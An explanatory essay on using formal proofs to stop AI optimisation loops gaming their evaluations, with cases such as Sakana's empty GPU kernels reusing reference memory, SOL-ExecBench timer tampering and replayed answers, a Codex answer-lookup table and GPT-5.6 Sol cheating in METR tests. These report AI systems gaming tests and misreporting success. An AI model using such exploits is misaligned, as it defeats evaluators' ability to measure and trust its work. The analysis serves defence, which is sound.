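# Formal verification against AI optimisers that game their evaluation

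## Optimisation loops, evaluators and proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A test checks the program's results on a few inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification permits, including those nobody would think to test. Proofs take a lot of work, so engineers have mostly kept them for software whose failure would be very damaging, such as aircraft controls and cryptographic libraries.

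AI has given the method another possible use. AI systems now search for faster code, better algorithms and better models through optimisation loops, in which they generate candidates, score each one automatically and build on the high scorers. A candidate may be a program, an algorithm, a proof or a trained model. The evaluator is everything used to score it: tests, timers, graders and the rules that combine their results. These loops often produce candidates that raise the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the evaluation.

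### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI published an optimisation loop for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor. Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in kernels, so faster ones make models cheaper to train and run, but few engineers write them well. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The models then speed up the CUDA code over successive rounds.

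In each round, four language models proposed a batch of four new GPU kernels. Their prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the models could identify the trend and extend it. The harness, the software that runs a candidate and records the measurements, then compiled each proposal, compared its output with PyTorch's and timed it. Proposals that passed went into an archive that supplied the examples for the next prompt. Ten rounds produced 40 candidates per operation, cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

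The operations came from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks. Its evaluator runs the reference program and the candidate on the same five random inputs and checks that the outputs match. It then runs each program 100 times and divides the reference's mean time by the candidate's. If the reference takes two milliseconds and the candidate one, the score is a twofold speedup. In a post introducing the benchmark, also titled *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab described GPU programming as a task with "strong verification mechanisms", by which it meant this comparison on random inputs.

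Sakana's headline claim was a speedup of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch on common operations, but the median was 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. The report also listed gains of more than 50 times on a few operations. The company released a dataset of over 17,000 GPU kernels that it called verified, which meant that they had passed the tests.

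The claim lasted about four days. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published GPU kernels and helped Sakana see that the system had found a way around the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), by the journalist Gareth Halfacree, includes the company's statement in an update of 24 February. The statement said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the check "in a number of cases", and that it could also find other exploits in the tasks. Sakana apologised and promised a revision. In their report, Lange and colleagues credit @main_horse and write that this happened in "a small percentage of cases". According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the true gain would be nearer 10%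 to 100% (a factor of 1.1 to 2).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later post on a repaired version of the benchmark, describes how a program can pass a comparison of outputs without computing anything. The harness first runs the PyTorch reference, which leaves the right answer in a block of graphics memory. If the candidate then receives the same block, uncleared, for its own output, it can do nothing and still pass, because the harness compares the reference's answer with itself. Since an empty program takes almost no time, the speedup looks enormous. Clark, in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had "essentially marked its own homework", though the mechanism is closer to copying from the answer sheet.

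### Why selection finds the holes

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs were enough by running 100 generated GPU kernels on both five and 100 random inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 produced wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned output of the wrong shape. None was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so five inputs sorted the batch as well as 100. This is decent evidence about kernels as language models first write them, but weak evidence about kernels that survive a search, because a search changes which candidates the evaluator has to test. More inputs would not have helped against the memory exploit either, since an empty program that picks up the reference's answer from memory passes 100 comparisons as easily as five.

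An optimisation loop reports its highest-scoring proposal, so it can return exploits even when they are rare. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand exploits an error in the evaluator and outscores every honest proposal. (The rate is invented for illustration.) A person who inspects a handful of proposals will almost certainly not see an exploit. A loop that draws 40 proposals for an operation has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%, of drawing at least one, and whenever it does, it reports an exploit as the winner. Over 250 operations, that makes about ten false winners.

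Even this understates the problem, because it assumes the proposals are independent. In Sakana's loop, a false winner entered the archive as correct and very fast, so it could appear last in the next prompt's list of examples, where the loop put the example most worth imitating.

A human programmer who forgets to launch her GPU kernel may also pass a harness that reuses memory. But she wants a fast matrix multiplication, so she fixes the code when she sees that it does nothing. An optimisation loop has no such check unless somebody builds one into the evaluator.

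Discarding suspiciously high scores doesn't solve the problem either, because some of them are real. Ouyang and colleagues found a 13-fold speedup in multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, where every entry off the diagonal is zero. The reference performed the full multiplication, including the zeros, while the candidate only scaled each row or column. People run these loops to find improvements like this, but from the score alone it looks like an exploit.

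Patching known exploits helps only for a while. Halfacree's original article, written before the correction, reported that Sakana had thrown out early results because the system reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. The company had met the problem before publication, yet a memory exploit still got through. The Stanford lab reports the same experience: "Even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge".

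Seven months later the company published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), with a stricter benchmark. The researchers ran an improved loop with newer models on 200 of the original tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 after they excluded the tasks that allowed exploits. Some of the false speedups had reached 50 to 120 times. This was a new run, not a recount of the February results, so it doesn't show how much of the first claim was false. It does show that more than half of a headline average can come from defects in the tasks.

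### What a proof adds to tests

The follow-up also added a filter before the hardware tests, in which language models read each proposal and vote on whether it is correct. On small balanced sets of 30 GPU kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the models were right in 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of error. The filter saves GPU time, but an optimisation loop can exploit its errors too. The paper calls these models verifiers, but a verifier in the strict sense accepts a candidate only when it has a proof that the candidate meets its specification.

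Such a specification usually has a form that Tony Hoare set out in 1969, building on work by Robert Floyd: if the precondition holds before the program runs, the postcondition holds after it. The precondition states what the program may assume about its inputs. The postcondition states what it owes in return. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list `a` of `n` whole numbers:

```
m = a[0]
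i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
return m
```

The precondition is that n is at least 1, since an empty list has no largest element. The postcondition has two clauses: m is at least as large as every element of the list, and m is an element of the list. Without the second clause, the specification is weak, meaning that wrong programs also satisfy it, such as one that returns the sum of the absolute values of all the elements.

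The proof uses an invariant because there are infinitely many lists and it cannot check each one. An invariant is a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the first i elements. When the loop starts, i is 1 and m is a[0], so the invariant holds. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant is now the postcondition. The loop always stops, because n − i shrinks by one on every pass.

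What remains is to show that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. If a[i] is no larger than m, then m stays as it is and nothing needs fixing. If a[i] is larger, m takes the value a[i], and the bound on the elements survives provided that:

> if a[k] ≤ m for every k < i, and a[i] > m, then a[k] ≤ a[i] for every k ≤ i.

This is a proof obligation, a statement about numbers that no longer contains any program code. It is true because a[k] ≤ m < a[i] for k below i, and the two sides are equal for k equal to i. The other half of the invariant, that m is one of the elements seen so far, holds because the program has just set m to a[i].

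An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can prove such obligations automatically. It is a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. The verifier gives it the negation of the obligation, which can be satisfied only if some list, position and value of m make the premises true and the conclusion false. If the solver reports that none exist, the obligation is proved. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `>` in the comparison, the solver could have returned a counterexample such as the list [5, 3] with i = 1 and m = 5, where the loop changes m from 5 to 3.

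SMT solvers can handle obligations of this sort with little help, but they can run out of time on harder ones, and in most tools somebody still has to supply the invariant. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a language model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program, the proof-checking core, confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Proof assistants can express nearly any mathematics, but the proof has to be found first. This approach suits an optimisation loop because the model that proposes the candidate can be made to propose the proof as well, and the model can be unreliable as long as the checking is reliable.

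A faulty candidate might instead start with m = 0 and scan the whole list. It gives the right answer for every list that contains a number of zero or more. If it is tested on five lists of 100 random numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, the chance of exposing the fault is about 4 in 10³⁰. The list [−1] exposes it, because the program returns 0. The postcondition therefore cannot be proved, so a verifier would not accept the program.

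The same reasoning applies to the empty GPU kernel. A suitable specification states what the output memory must contain after the run, whatever it contained before. A program that writes nothing leaves the old contents in place, and these are incorrect for nearly every starting state. The test harness missed this because it tried only one starting state, in which the old contents were already correct.

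### Sound, complete and undecidable

How far to trust a verifier depends on whether it is sound and complete. It is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, within the verifier's model of the machine. It is complete if it accepts every candidate that meets the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

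No verifier can accept every correct program, reject every incorrect one and always finish. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine whether every program has it. Examples include "returns the largest element" and "computes the same function as this reference".

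Ouyang and colleagues defend testing by appealing to a closely related result, the undecidability of the halting problem. They observe that checking whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable in general, and that random testing is the usual practical substitute. They add that it suits GPU kernels for neural networks particularly well, because the control flow is simple and most of the risk is numerical. Their point about control flow is fair, but undecidability is a weaker argument for testing than it seems. It rules out a method that settles every program, which an optimisation loop doesn't need. The loop can reject any candidate its verifier cannot settle within, say, a minute. It will lose some good candidates that way, perhaps including the fastest, but it will not accept a bad one because the verifier failed to reach a decision.

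The theorem does not apply to many of the benchmark's tasks, because they fix the size of the input and a harness can impose a time limit, so in principle someone could try every input. One example in the KernelBench prompts adds two rows of 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that makes 2⁸¹⁹² possible inputs, a figure with more than 2,400 digits. Testing them all would take far too long, but a proof can cover them without testing each one.

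Ouyang and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2025, two days before Sakana's announcement. Its appendix suggests that future work "could investigate formal verification tools to provide stronger guarantees of equivalence". This is an early proposal to use proofs on GPU kernels written by language models, but it would be a stretch to call it the first proposal of proofs against gaming. The passage discusses the limits of random testing for equivalence and does not mention gaming, and the idea of proving a program correct rather than only testing it goes back to Floyd's and Hoare's work.

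### From the score to the intention

S(c) is the score of a candidate c, and I is the property the designer intends c to have. The loop searches for the c with the highest S(c), and the designer hopes that a high S(c) implies I. For the AI CUDA Engineer, S was the measured speedup of any candidate that passed the comparison of outputs, and I was something like "performs this operation correctly, and faster, in real use". The empty GPU kernel had a very high S but did not have property I.

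A verifier restricts the search to candidates with a proof of some specification P. That is a different thing from a proof of I. I is an intention in somebody's head, while P is a text. To get from an accepted candidate to the intended property, three statements must all be true:

1. The candidate as run behaves like the candidate as modelled.
2. The candidate as modelled satisfies P.
3. Anything that satisfies P also has the property I.

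A sound verifier establishes that the modelled candidate satisfies the specification P. The people who build the model and write the specification have to establish that the model matches the real candidate and that P expresses the intended requirement.

The model can fail to match the machine for ordinary reasons, such as rounding. A proof may treat numbers as exact, while a graphics processor rounds them after each operation. Two programs that add the same thousand numbers in a different order are then equal in the model but give slightly different results on the chip. If the model includes rounding, exact equality with the reference is usually false, so P has to specify the largest acceptable difference. Lange and colleagues' follow-up test, for instance, required agreement to within 0.00001.

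The step from P to I can fail even when the proof is correct and the machine behaves as modelled. Some of the original KernelBench tasks required a calculation whose answer is always the same. Softmax, a common operation in neural networks, turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to one, so the mean of its output is 1/n whatever the input. According to the Stanford lab, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, flagged tasks of this type when it reviewed the benchmark. The lab repaired others in which a softmax came after a global mean and produced only ones. In February, Sakana highlighted an 84-fold speedup on a task that lists a convolution, a mean, an addition, a softmax and a further function in that order, which looks like the same defect.

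If a task's output is the same constant for every input, a GPU kernel that skips the convolution and writes the constant is correct. A verifier checking the property P, "gives the same output as the reference on every input", would rightly accept this kernel, even though the designer wanted a faster convolution. A loop with a verifier still keeps the highest-scoring candidates that pass. Selection that once favoured exploiting reused memory can now favour exploiting errors in the model of the machine, gaps in the wording of P or flaws in the timing measurement.

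## Which observed exploits a proof can stop

A proof about the contents of the output memory would have stopped the AI CUDA Engineer's empty GPU kernels. Many other exploits leave the outputs correct, so a verifier that checks only outputs would accept them. Several research groups have counted exploits in large experiments, so it is possible to estimate what share of them proofs could stop.

### How often optimisers game their evaluations

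The published rates run from about 15% to more than 80%, mainly because the studies count different things.

The low figure comes from Nvidia. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, present a benchmark of 235 GPU programming problems drawn from 124 AI models. They needed a strong baseline for each problem, so they ran an optimisation loop in which several agents worked on the same problem separately and could build on each other's accepted code in the next round. Run-time checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions for gaming, or 14.5% of the total:

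- 259 computed in lower numerical precision than the problem called for and converted the result back.
- 134 overrode the functions that measure time.
- 100 hid work on an unsynchronised stream, a queue of GPU operations that the timer did not watch.
- 67 saved the answer from the correctness check and replayed it during the timed runs.

The other 29 were rarer types, such as moving work to a background thread. In this study, gaming means breaking a rule in a way the checks could recognise, so the count misses whatever got past them. Lin and colleagues had also dropped problems whose definitions let agents get high speedups without faster code, so the rate applies to a benchmark from which they had already removed the loopholes they knew of.

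The high figures come from a much broader definition, used in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 conference paper that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprinted in *SpecBench*, their larger follow-up. Agents built on three leading models of late 2025 spent 100 steps improving their solution to each of 43 KernelBench tasks and ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems. The agents could see a public score but not the researchers' private score. For KernelBench, the public score was the speedup of the GPU kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used the kernel. For ALE-Bench, the public score covered a few test cases and the private score covered the full set.

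The researchers counted a KernelBench run as reward hacking if there was a speedup in the public score but not in the private score, or if the private evaluation failed. By this standard, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were reward hacking. Without countermeasures, the KernelBench rate ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

This definition covers a lot of honest work. If a correct GPU kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 1% of training time, training gets about 0.5% faster. Measurement noise can easily make that look like a slowdown, and the study would then record a hack. The 73.8% is therefore a good estimate of how often a gain on the public score failed to carry over, but not of how often agents cheated.

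*SpecBench* uses a third definition. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system, and subtracts the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Ordinary bugs widen this gap too. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each type of query worked alone but the parts did not share information. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare.

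There is fairly good evidence that search makes the problem worse. In the KernelBench experiment, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. We would expect this if honest improvements run out before exploits do. The researchers also tried having the model review its own history for signs of gaming. On KernelBench, two of the four review schedules cut the rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two had no useful effect. On ALE-Bench, one of the schedules that had helped on KernelBench raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

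*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports seemingly contrary evidence that reward hacking declined over successive agents produced by an optimisation loop. It applied the same public and private scoring to 38 pairings of a GPU kernel with a training workload. But the loop had selected those agents on other kinds of task, so it had put no pressure on their GPU kernel scores. Better agents may well cheat less on average while a long search against one score still finds ways to exploit it.

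### What gaming does to the headline

A modest number of exploits can change the conclusion of a study. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, re-examined the 250 KernelBench tasks with seven models, keeping the fastest correct answer out of five attempts. ("Verified" refers to stricter tests. The benchmark uses no proofs.) They made two changes to the evaluator:

- Each candidate had to be correct on four sets of inputs: the originals, the originals times 3, the originals times 0.01, and the originals with the sign reversed.
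- The PyTorch reference ran with TF32 switched on, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia chips by keeping fewer digits of each number.

The average speedup over PyTorch of GPU kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times. The extra inputs exposed a wrong program from at least one model on 35 tasks, and the faster reference at least halved at least one model's speedup on 59. A proof could have helped with the 35 tasks but not with the 59, because there the programs were correct and the original reference was slow.

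The choice of rules matters even more in tests of what a model can do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that there were over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

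| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

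### What the specification would have to state

These studies sort exploits by how they work or how they were caught. For formal verification, it is more useful to sort them by what a specification would have to state to exclude them.

| Exploit | Would a proof about outputs exclude it? | What the specification would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs on untested inputs | Yes | The right output for every permitted input and every starting state |
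| Lowered numerical precision | Sometimes | The arithmetic to use, or a tight bound on the error |
| Tampering with timing | No | Nothing about outputs is enough; the clock itself needs protection |
| Calling the library routine that the candidate was meant to replace | No, because the outputs are right | A separate rule about which code may do the work |
| Speed tuned to the benchmark's own inputs | No | A claim about running time on other inputs |

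#### Wrong outputs on untested inputs

Proofs work best against exploits that pass the tests but give wrong outputs on other inputs. One KernelBench task asks for a fast ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the data had the dimensions used in the test, and ran a genuine GPU kernel otherwise. It scored a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing other dimensions would not have caught the exploit, because the program is correct on those. They caught it by reversing the signs of the inputs. A verifier doesn't need to guess which inputs to try, because the specification requires each output to be the larger of its input and 0, and any negative number in data of the tested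 dimensions is a counterexample.

In a more elaborate case from *SpecBench*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the loop selected the table because it scored higher. Requiring a proof of correctness would have ruled out the table. It would also have ruled out the real compiler, which failed more than half of the hidden tests, so a proof requirement doesn't by itself give credit for honest partial work.

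Writing more tests, the obvious alternative, had mixed results when Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, as the hidden tests did. The gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

A proof can also stop memory exploits. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write GPU kernels by reinforcement learning, reports a fault like the one behind Sakana's false speedups, except that a program could compute part of its output and take the rest from the reference's answer. The specification that rules out the empty GPU kernel also rules this out, provided it covers every element of the output.

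A proof can miss many failures if its precondition is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It had passed a well-known suite of over 900 test programs, yet it failed about 17% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. In nearly all the failures, it compiled an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The well-known suite had not tested invalid programs. A specification that begins "if the input is a valid C program" would also have excluded them, so the proof would have succeeded despite these failures.

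GPU kernels for training carry a similar risk. Training needs both the output and its gradients, which describe how the output changes when the inputs or weights change. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* mentions disabling gradients as one exploit that a single edit can introduce. A proof about the output alone would miss this exploit, but the gradients are easy to add to the postcondition.

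#### Lowered numerical precision

In exact arithmetic, the variance of a set of numbers equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. An optimiser may use this formula because it needs fewer passes over memory than the usual method. But a chip rounds its results, so when the two terms are nearly equal, subtracting them destroys most of the accurate digits.

GPT-5.5 used this formula in a GPU kernel that normalises its data. The tolerance was 0.001, and the kernel's error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs. The error rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, and to 0.089 when they multiplied them by 0.01. This looks like an honest mistake, but an optimisation loop that rewards speed will still favour it. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would accept the kernel on every input.

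One way to exclude the program is to bound the error by requiring that

> |candidate(x) − reference(x)| ≤ τ for every permitted x.

Whether a program meets the specification then depends on τ. Suppose a program computes a number near 1 correctly and then rounds it once to 16-bit precision, which introduces an error of at most about 0.0005. If τ is 0.001, the program meets the specification and a verifier would be right to accept it. If τ is 0.00001, the tolerance in Sakana's later benchmark, the program fails to meet the specification.

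An honest GPU kernel can pass every test at a tight tolerance that nobody can prove it always meets, because a proof must cover the worst case and tests usually cover typical ones. When a program adds a million numbers one after another in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors mostly cancel, and the typical error is around 0.00006 of the sum of their absolute values. The standard worst-case bound is 0.06, about a thousand times larger. Lin and colleagues set their tolerances by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin, which is sensible for tests but may be unprovable as a specification.

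The other way is to specify the arithmetic, such as by requiring 32-bit precision throughout. This rules out lowering precision to gain speed, but it also forbids some legitimate speedups. Lin and colleagues themselves allow lower precision on problems that do not need all 32 bits, provided that the data types match and the result stays within tight tolerances. Zhang and colleagues went further and gave the reference a lower-precision mode because practitioners use it anyway. Lowering precision may therefore be gaming on one benchmark and normal engineering on another. Writing a specification at least forces the designer to decide which it is before the search starts.

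#### Tampering with timing

A program can compute the right answer while interfering with the clock or hiding its work from the timer. A graphics processor takes its instructions from queues, and a timer that measures only one queue doesn't count work placed in another. The program then appears to finish immediately, and its output may still arrive before the harness checks it.

A specification could in principle require the output to be complete when the timer stops. Proving this would take a model of the queues, the timer and the software around them, so the proof would be mostly about the harness. A proof about the candidate's outputs does not stop these exploits, so whoever builds the harness has to block them.

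#### Calling the routine that the candidate was meant to replace

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four common patterns of reward hacking on KernelBench. The model calls an existing library operation instead of writing CUDA code, writes CUDA code but never calls it, submits an empty program that reuses the reference's memory, or benefits from errors in how the timer synchronises with the work. A proof about outputs would exclude only the empty program.

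*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six variations that appeared while GPT-5 was being trained by reinforcement learning. Some programs call the standard routine and pass its result through a GPU kernel that only copies it. Others add zero to the data, or place the optimised code in a branch that never runs. An existing routine still computes the result, so the outputs are generally right. Proving that they match the reference is especially easy, because the candidate is more or less the same program as the reference.

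Tehrani and colleagues' first defence is a rule about the program's text. A tool starts where execution begins, follows every name the code mentions, and requires at least one of them to be a GPU kernel. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a rule, but the rule is weak. A kernel that only copies data satisfies it, and so does one mentioned only in a branch that never runs. They therefore added a language-model judge, which can recognise such tricks but can also make mistakes.

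Whether calling a fast library counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. It is fine for someone who needs a fast matrix multiplication, but not for someone measuring or training a model's ability to write GPU kernels. The same applies to METR's evaluation, where GPT-5.6 Sol in one task extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A proof that the submitted answer is correct would succeed, but METR wanted to know whether the model could solve the task, which is a fact about the model that no specification of the answer can express.

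#### Speed tuned to the benchmark's own inputs

A candidate can be correct on every input but fast only on the ones the evaluator times. Programmers often do this on purpose, because a GPU kernel written for one size of data can be faster than a general one. Zhang and colleagues accept this as ordinary practice, so they kept the sizes fixed in all four sets of inputs. They measured speed only on the original set.

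Exploits are hard to tell from legitimate tuning, even by reading the code. Zhang and colleagues asked two language models to inspect the 453 GPU kernels that still beat PyTorch after both changes. The models agreed on six suspected exploits. A manual review found that four were real and two were legitimate tuning for a fixed size.

A proof of validity would not stop the overfitting seen in the ALE-Bench results. Those tasks ask for good schedules or packings, and a specification can easily require that the solutions be valid. An agent that tunes its program to the public test cases still produces valid solutions on unseen cases, but they are worse. To rule this out, the specification would have to guarantee quality or speed on unseen cases, which is usually much harder to prove.

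### How much of SOL-ExecBench a proof would reach

This sorting gives a rough estimate for the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected. (The percentages below are arithmetic on their counts. They did not group them this way.)

The simplest specification of equivalence requires the same output as the reference, in exact arithmetic, from a single run with a fresh start. It would reject none of the 560 submissions in the four main groups. Exact arithmetic has no rounding, so lowering the precision doesn't change the output. Replaying a saved answer requires an earlier run, and the specification covers only one. It also doesn't cover timing.

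If the specification also covered repeated runs, it would apply to the 67 submissions (11%) that replayed saved outputs. The version that Lin and colleagues describe identifies its input by memory address, so it returns a stale answer when new data arrives at the same address. A proof about every sequence of runs would therefore fail. It would not fail if the program compared the data itself before reusing an answer, because the output would then always be right.

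If the specification also includes the arithmetic, or a sufficiently tight error bound, a proof would rule out the 259 submissions that lowered precision, bringing the total to 326, or 55%. Of the 29 rarer cases, some skip the calculation after the first successful check, which a proof about repeated runs would rule out, while others hide work from the timer. Even if all 29 counted, the total would only reach 355, or 60%. The other 234 submissions, or 40%, tampered with the timing functions or hid work from them, and no specification of the outputs would rule them out.

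These figures probably understate the value of proofs because of how gaming was counted. If a submission gives a wrong answer in the tests, the SOL-ExecBench harness marks it as incorrect without having to classify it as gaming. A submission that is wrong only on untested inputs can pass unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues' extra inputs exposed programs of this kind on 35 tasks. A proof that covered every input and modelled the rounding would have caught them without anyone having to think of reversing the signs.

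## Proving that optimised code matches its reference

Writing a good specification is often the hardest part of formal verification. Most of that work is unnecessary for optimised code, because the slow program it replaces already defines the right output for every input. Equivalence checking uses this reference program as the specification and proves that the optimised program gives the same outputs on all permitted inputs. This method still relies on the reference being correct, but it doesn't require a new postcondition for each task.

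The idea comes from compilers, which translate programs into machine code and make them faster. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly takes a huge amount of work. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each translation after the compiler produces it. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler works internally, so it works just as well when a language model produces the translation.

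Superoptimisation, the search for the fastest program that does the same job as a given one, also needs this kind of check. In 2013, years before optimisers used language models to write candidate programs, Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken built an optimisation loop with a verifier at the end. It made random changes to short pieces of machine code, kept the versions that did well on tests and estimated speed, and then tried to prove the best ones equivalent to the original.

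Sharma and Aiken later helped build Volta, which *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels.

### Running two GPU kernels on symbols

A GPU kernel is harder to check than ordinary machine code because thousands of threads run at once and the hardware determines their order. The threads come in blocks of up to 1,024, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a location while another reads or writes to it and nothing forces an order, so the result depends on which gets there first. Programmers prevent races with barriers, which are points that no thread can pass until the others have arrived. If threads wait at barriers that can never open, the program deadlocks.

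Volta reads PTX, the lowest-level Nvidia code with public documentation. Compilers for several GPU languages produce PTX, so Volta can compare programs regardless of who wrote them or how. It also needs the sizes and locations of the inputs and outputs.

Driscoll and colleagues explain the method with softmax. They use four inputs, but two are enough to show every step. In the ordinary version, thread number t (0 or 1) runs this program, where `buf` is in shared memory:

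```
buf[t] = exp(x[t])
barrier
y[t] = buf[t] / (buf[0] + buf[1])
```

The online version comes from FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the attention operation in language models. It doesn't use shared memory. Each thread reads the inputs once and keeps track of the largest so far, m, and a running sum, d:

```
m = -infinity
d = 0
for i in 0, 1:
    new_m = max(m, x[i])
    d = d * exp(m - new_m) + exp(x[i] - new_m)
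    m = new_m
y[t] = exp(x[t] - m) / d
```

Volta runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. The input x[0] is simply x₀, and each operation builds a longer formula. In the ordinary version, Volta runs thread 0 until it stops at the barrier, then thread 1. Once both have arrived, the barrier opens and each thread finishes. The first output is then:

> y₀ = exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

In the online version, m is x₀ and d is 1 after the first pass through the loop. The second pass changes m to the larger of the two inputs, which we can call M, and d to exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M). The first output is:

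> y₀ = exp(x₀ − M) / (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M))

During the run, Volta also records which threads have read or written each memory location since they last synchronised. If the programmer had left out the barrier in the ordinary version, thread 0 would run straight to the end and read `buf[1]` on the way. When Volta then ran thread 1, which writes to `buf[1]`, it would find a read and a write with no barrier between them and report a race. A test on a real chip could easily miss this mistake, because neighbouring threads often run in step.

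Deadlocks are simpler to detect. If every unfinished thread is waiting and no barrier can open, Volta reports a deadlock.

### Covering every schedule

Volta runs each program under only one schedule. Even two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so trying every schedule is impractical for a real GPU kernel. Volta instead relies on a confluence lemma, under which any two partial runs from the same starting point can continue to the same state.

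The reason is that steps by different threads can usually be swapped. If two threads are both ready to move, and their next steps touch different memory locations or only read, their order makes no difference. If the steps touch the same location and at least one writes to it, there is a race, which Volta reports. Without races, swapping neighbouring steps can turn any schedule into any other without changing the result. Driscoll and colleagues checked the lemma in Agda, a proof assistant.

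So if Volta finds no race or deadlock under its own schedule, there is none under any other, and every schedule gives the same formulas. This holds only because the data cannot affect which locations the threads touch or which barriers they reach. If it could, a thread might touch a location or reach a barrier under one schedule but not under another.

### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

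The two formulas for y₀ look different, so Volta has to find out whether they are equal for every x₀ and x₁. Cross-multiplying removes the fractions and leaves two products to compare:

> exp(x₀) · [exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M)]
>
> exp(x₀ − M) · [exp(x₀) + exp(x₁)]

Both expand to exp(2x₀ − M) + exp(x₀ + x₁ − M), so the outputs are equal. The same calculation works for y₁.

For larger programs, Volta subtracts one formula from the other and collects the result into a sum of terms of the form p · exp(h), where p and h are polynomials in the inputs and no two terms have the same h. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With a single input x, one of the exponentials eventually outgrows all the others as x increases. The other terms can't cancel that one, so its p must be zero, and the same argument then applies to the remaining terms. Volta therefore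 only has to collect terms and check whether any remain.

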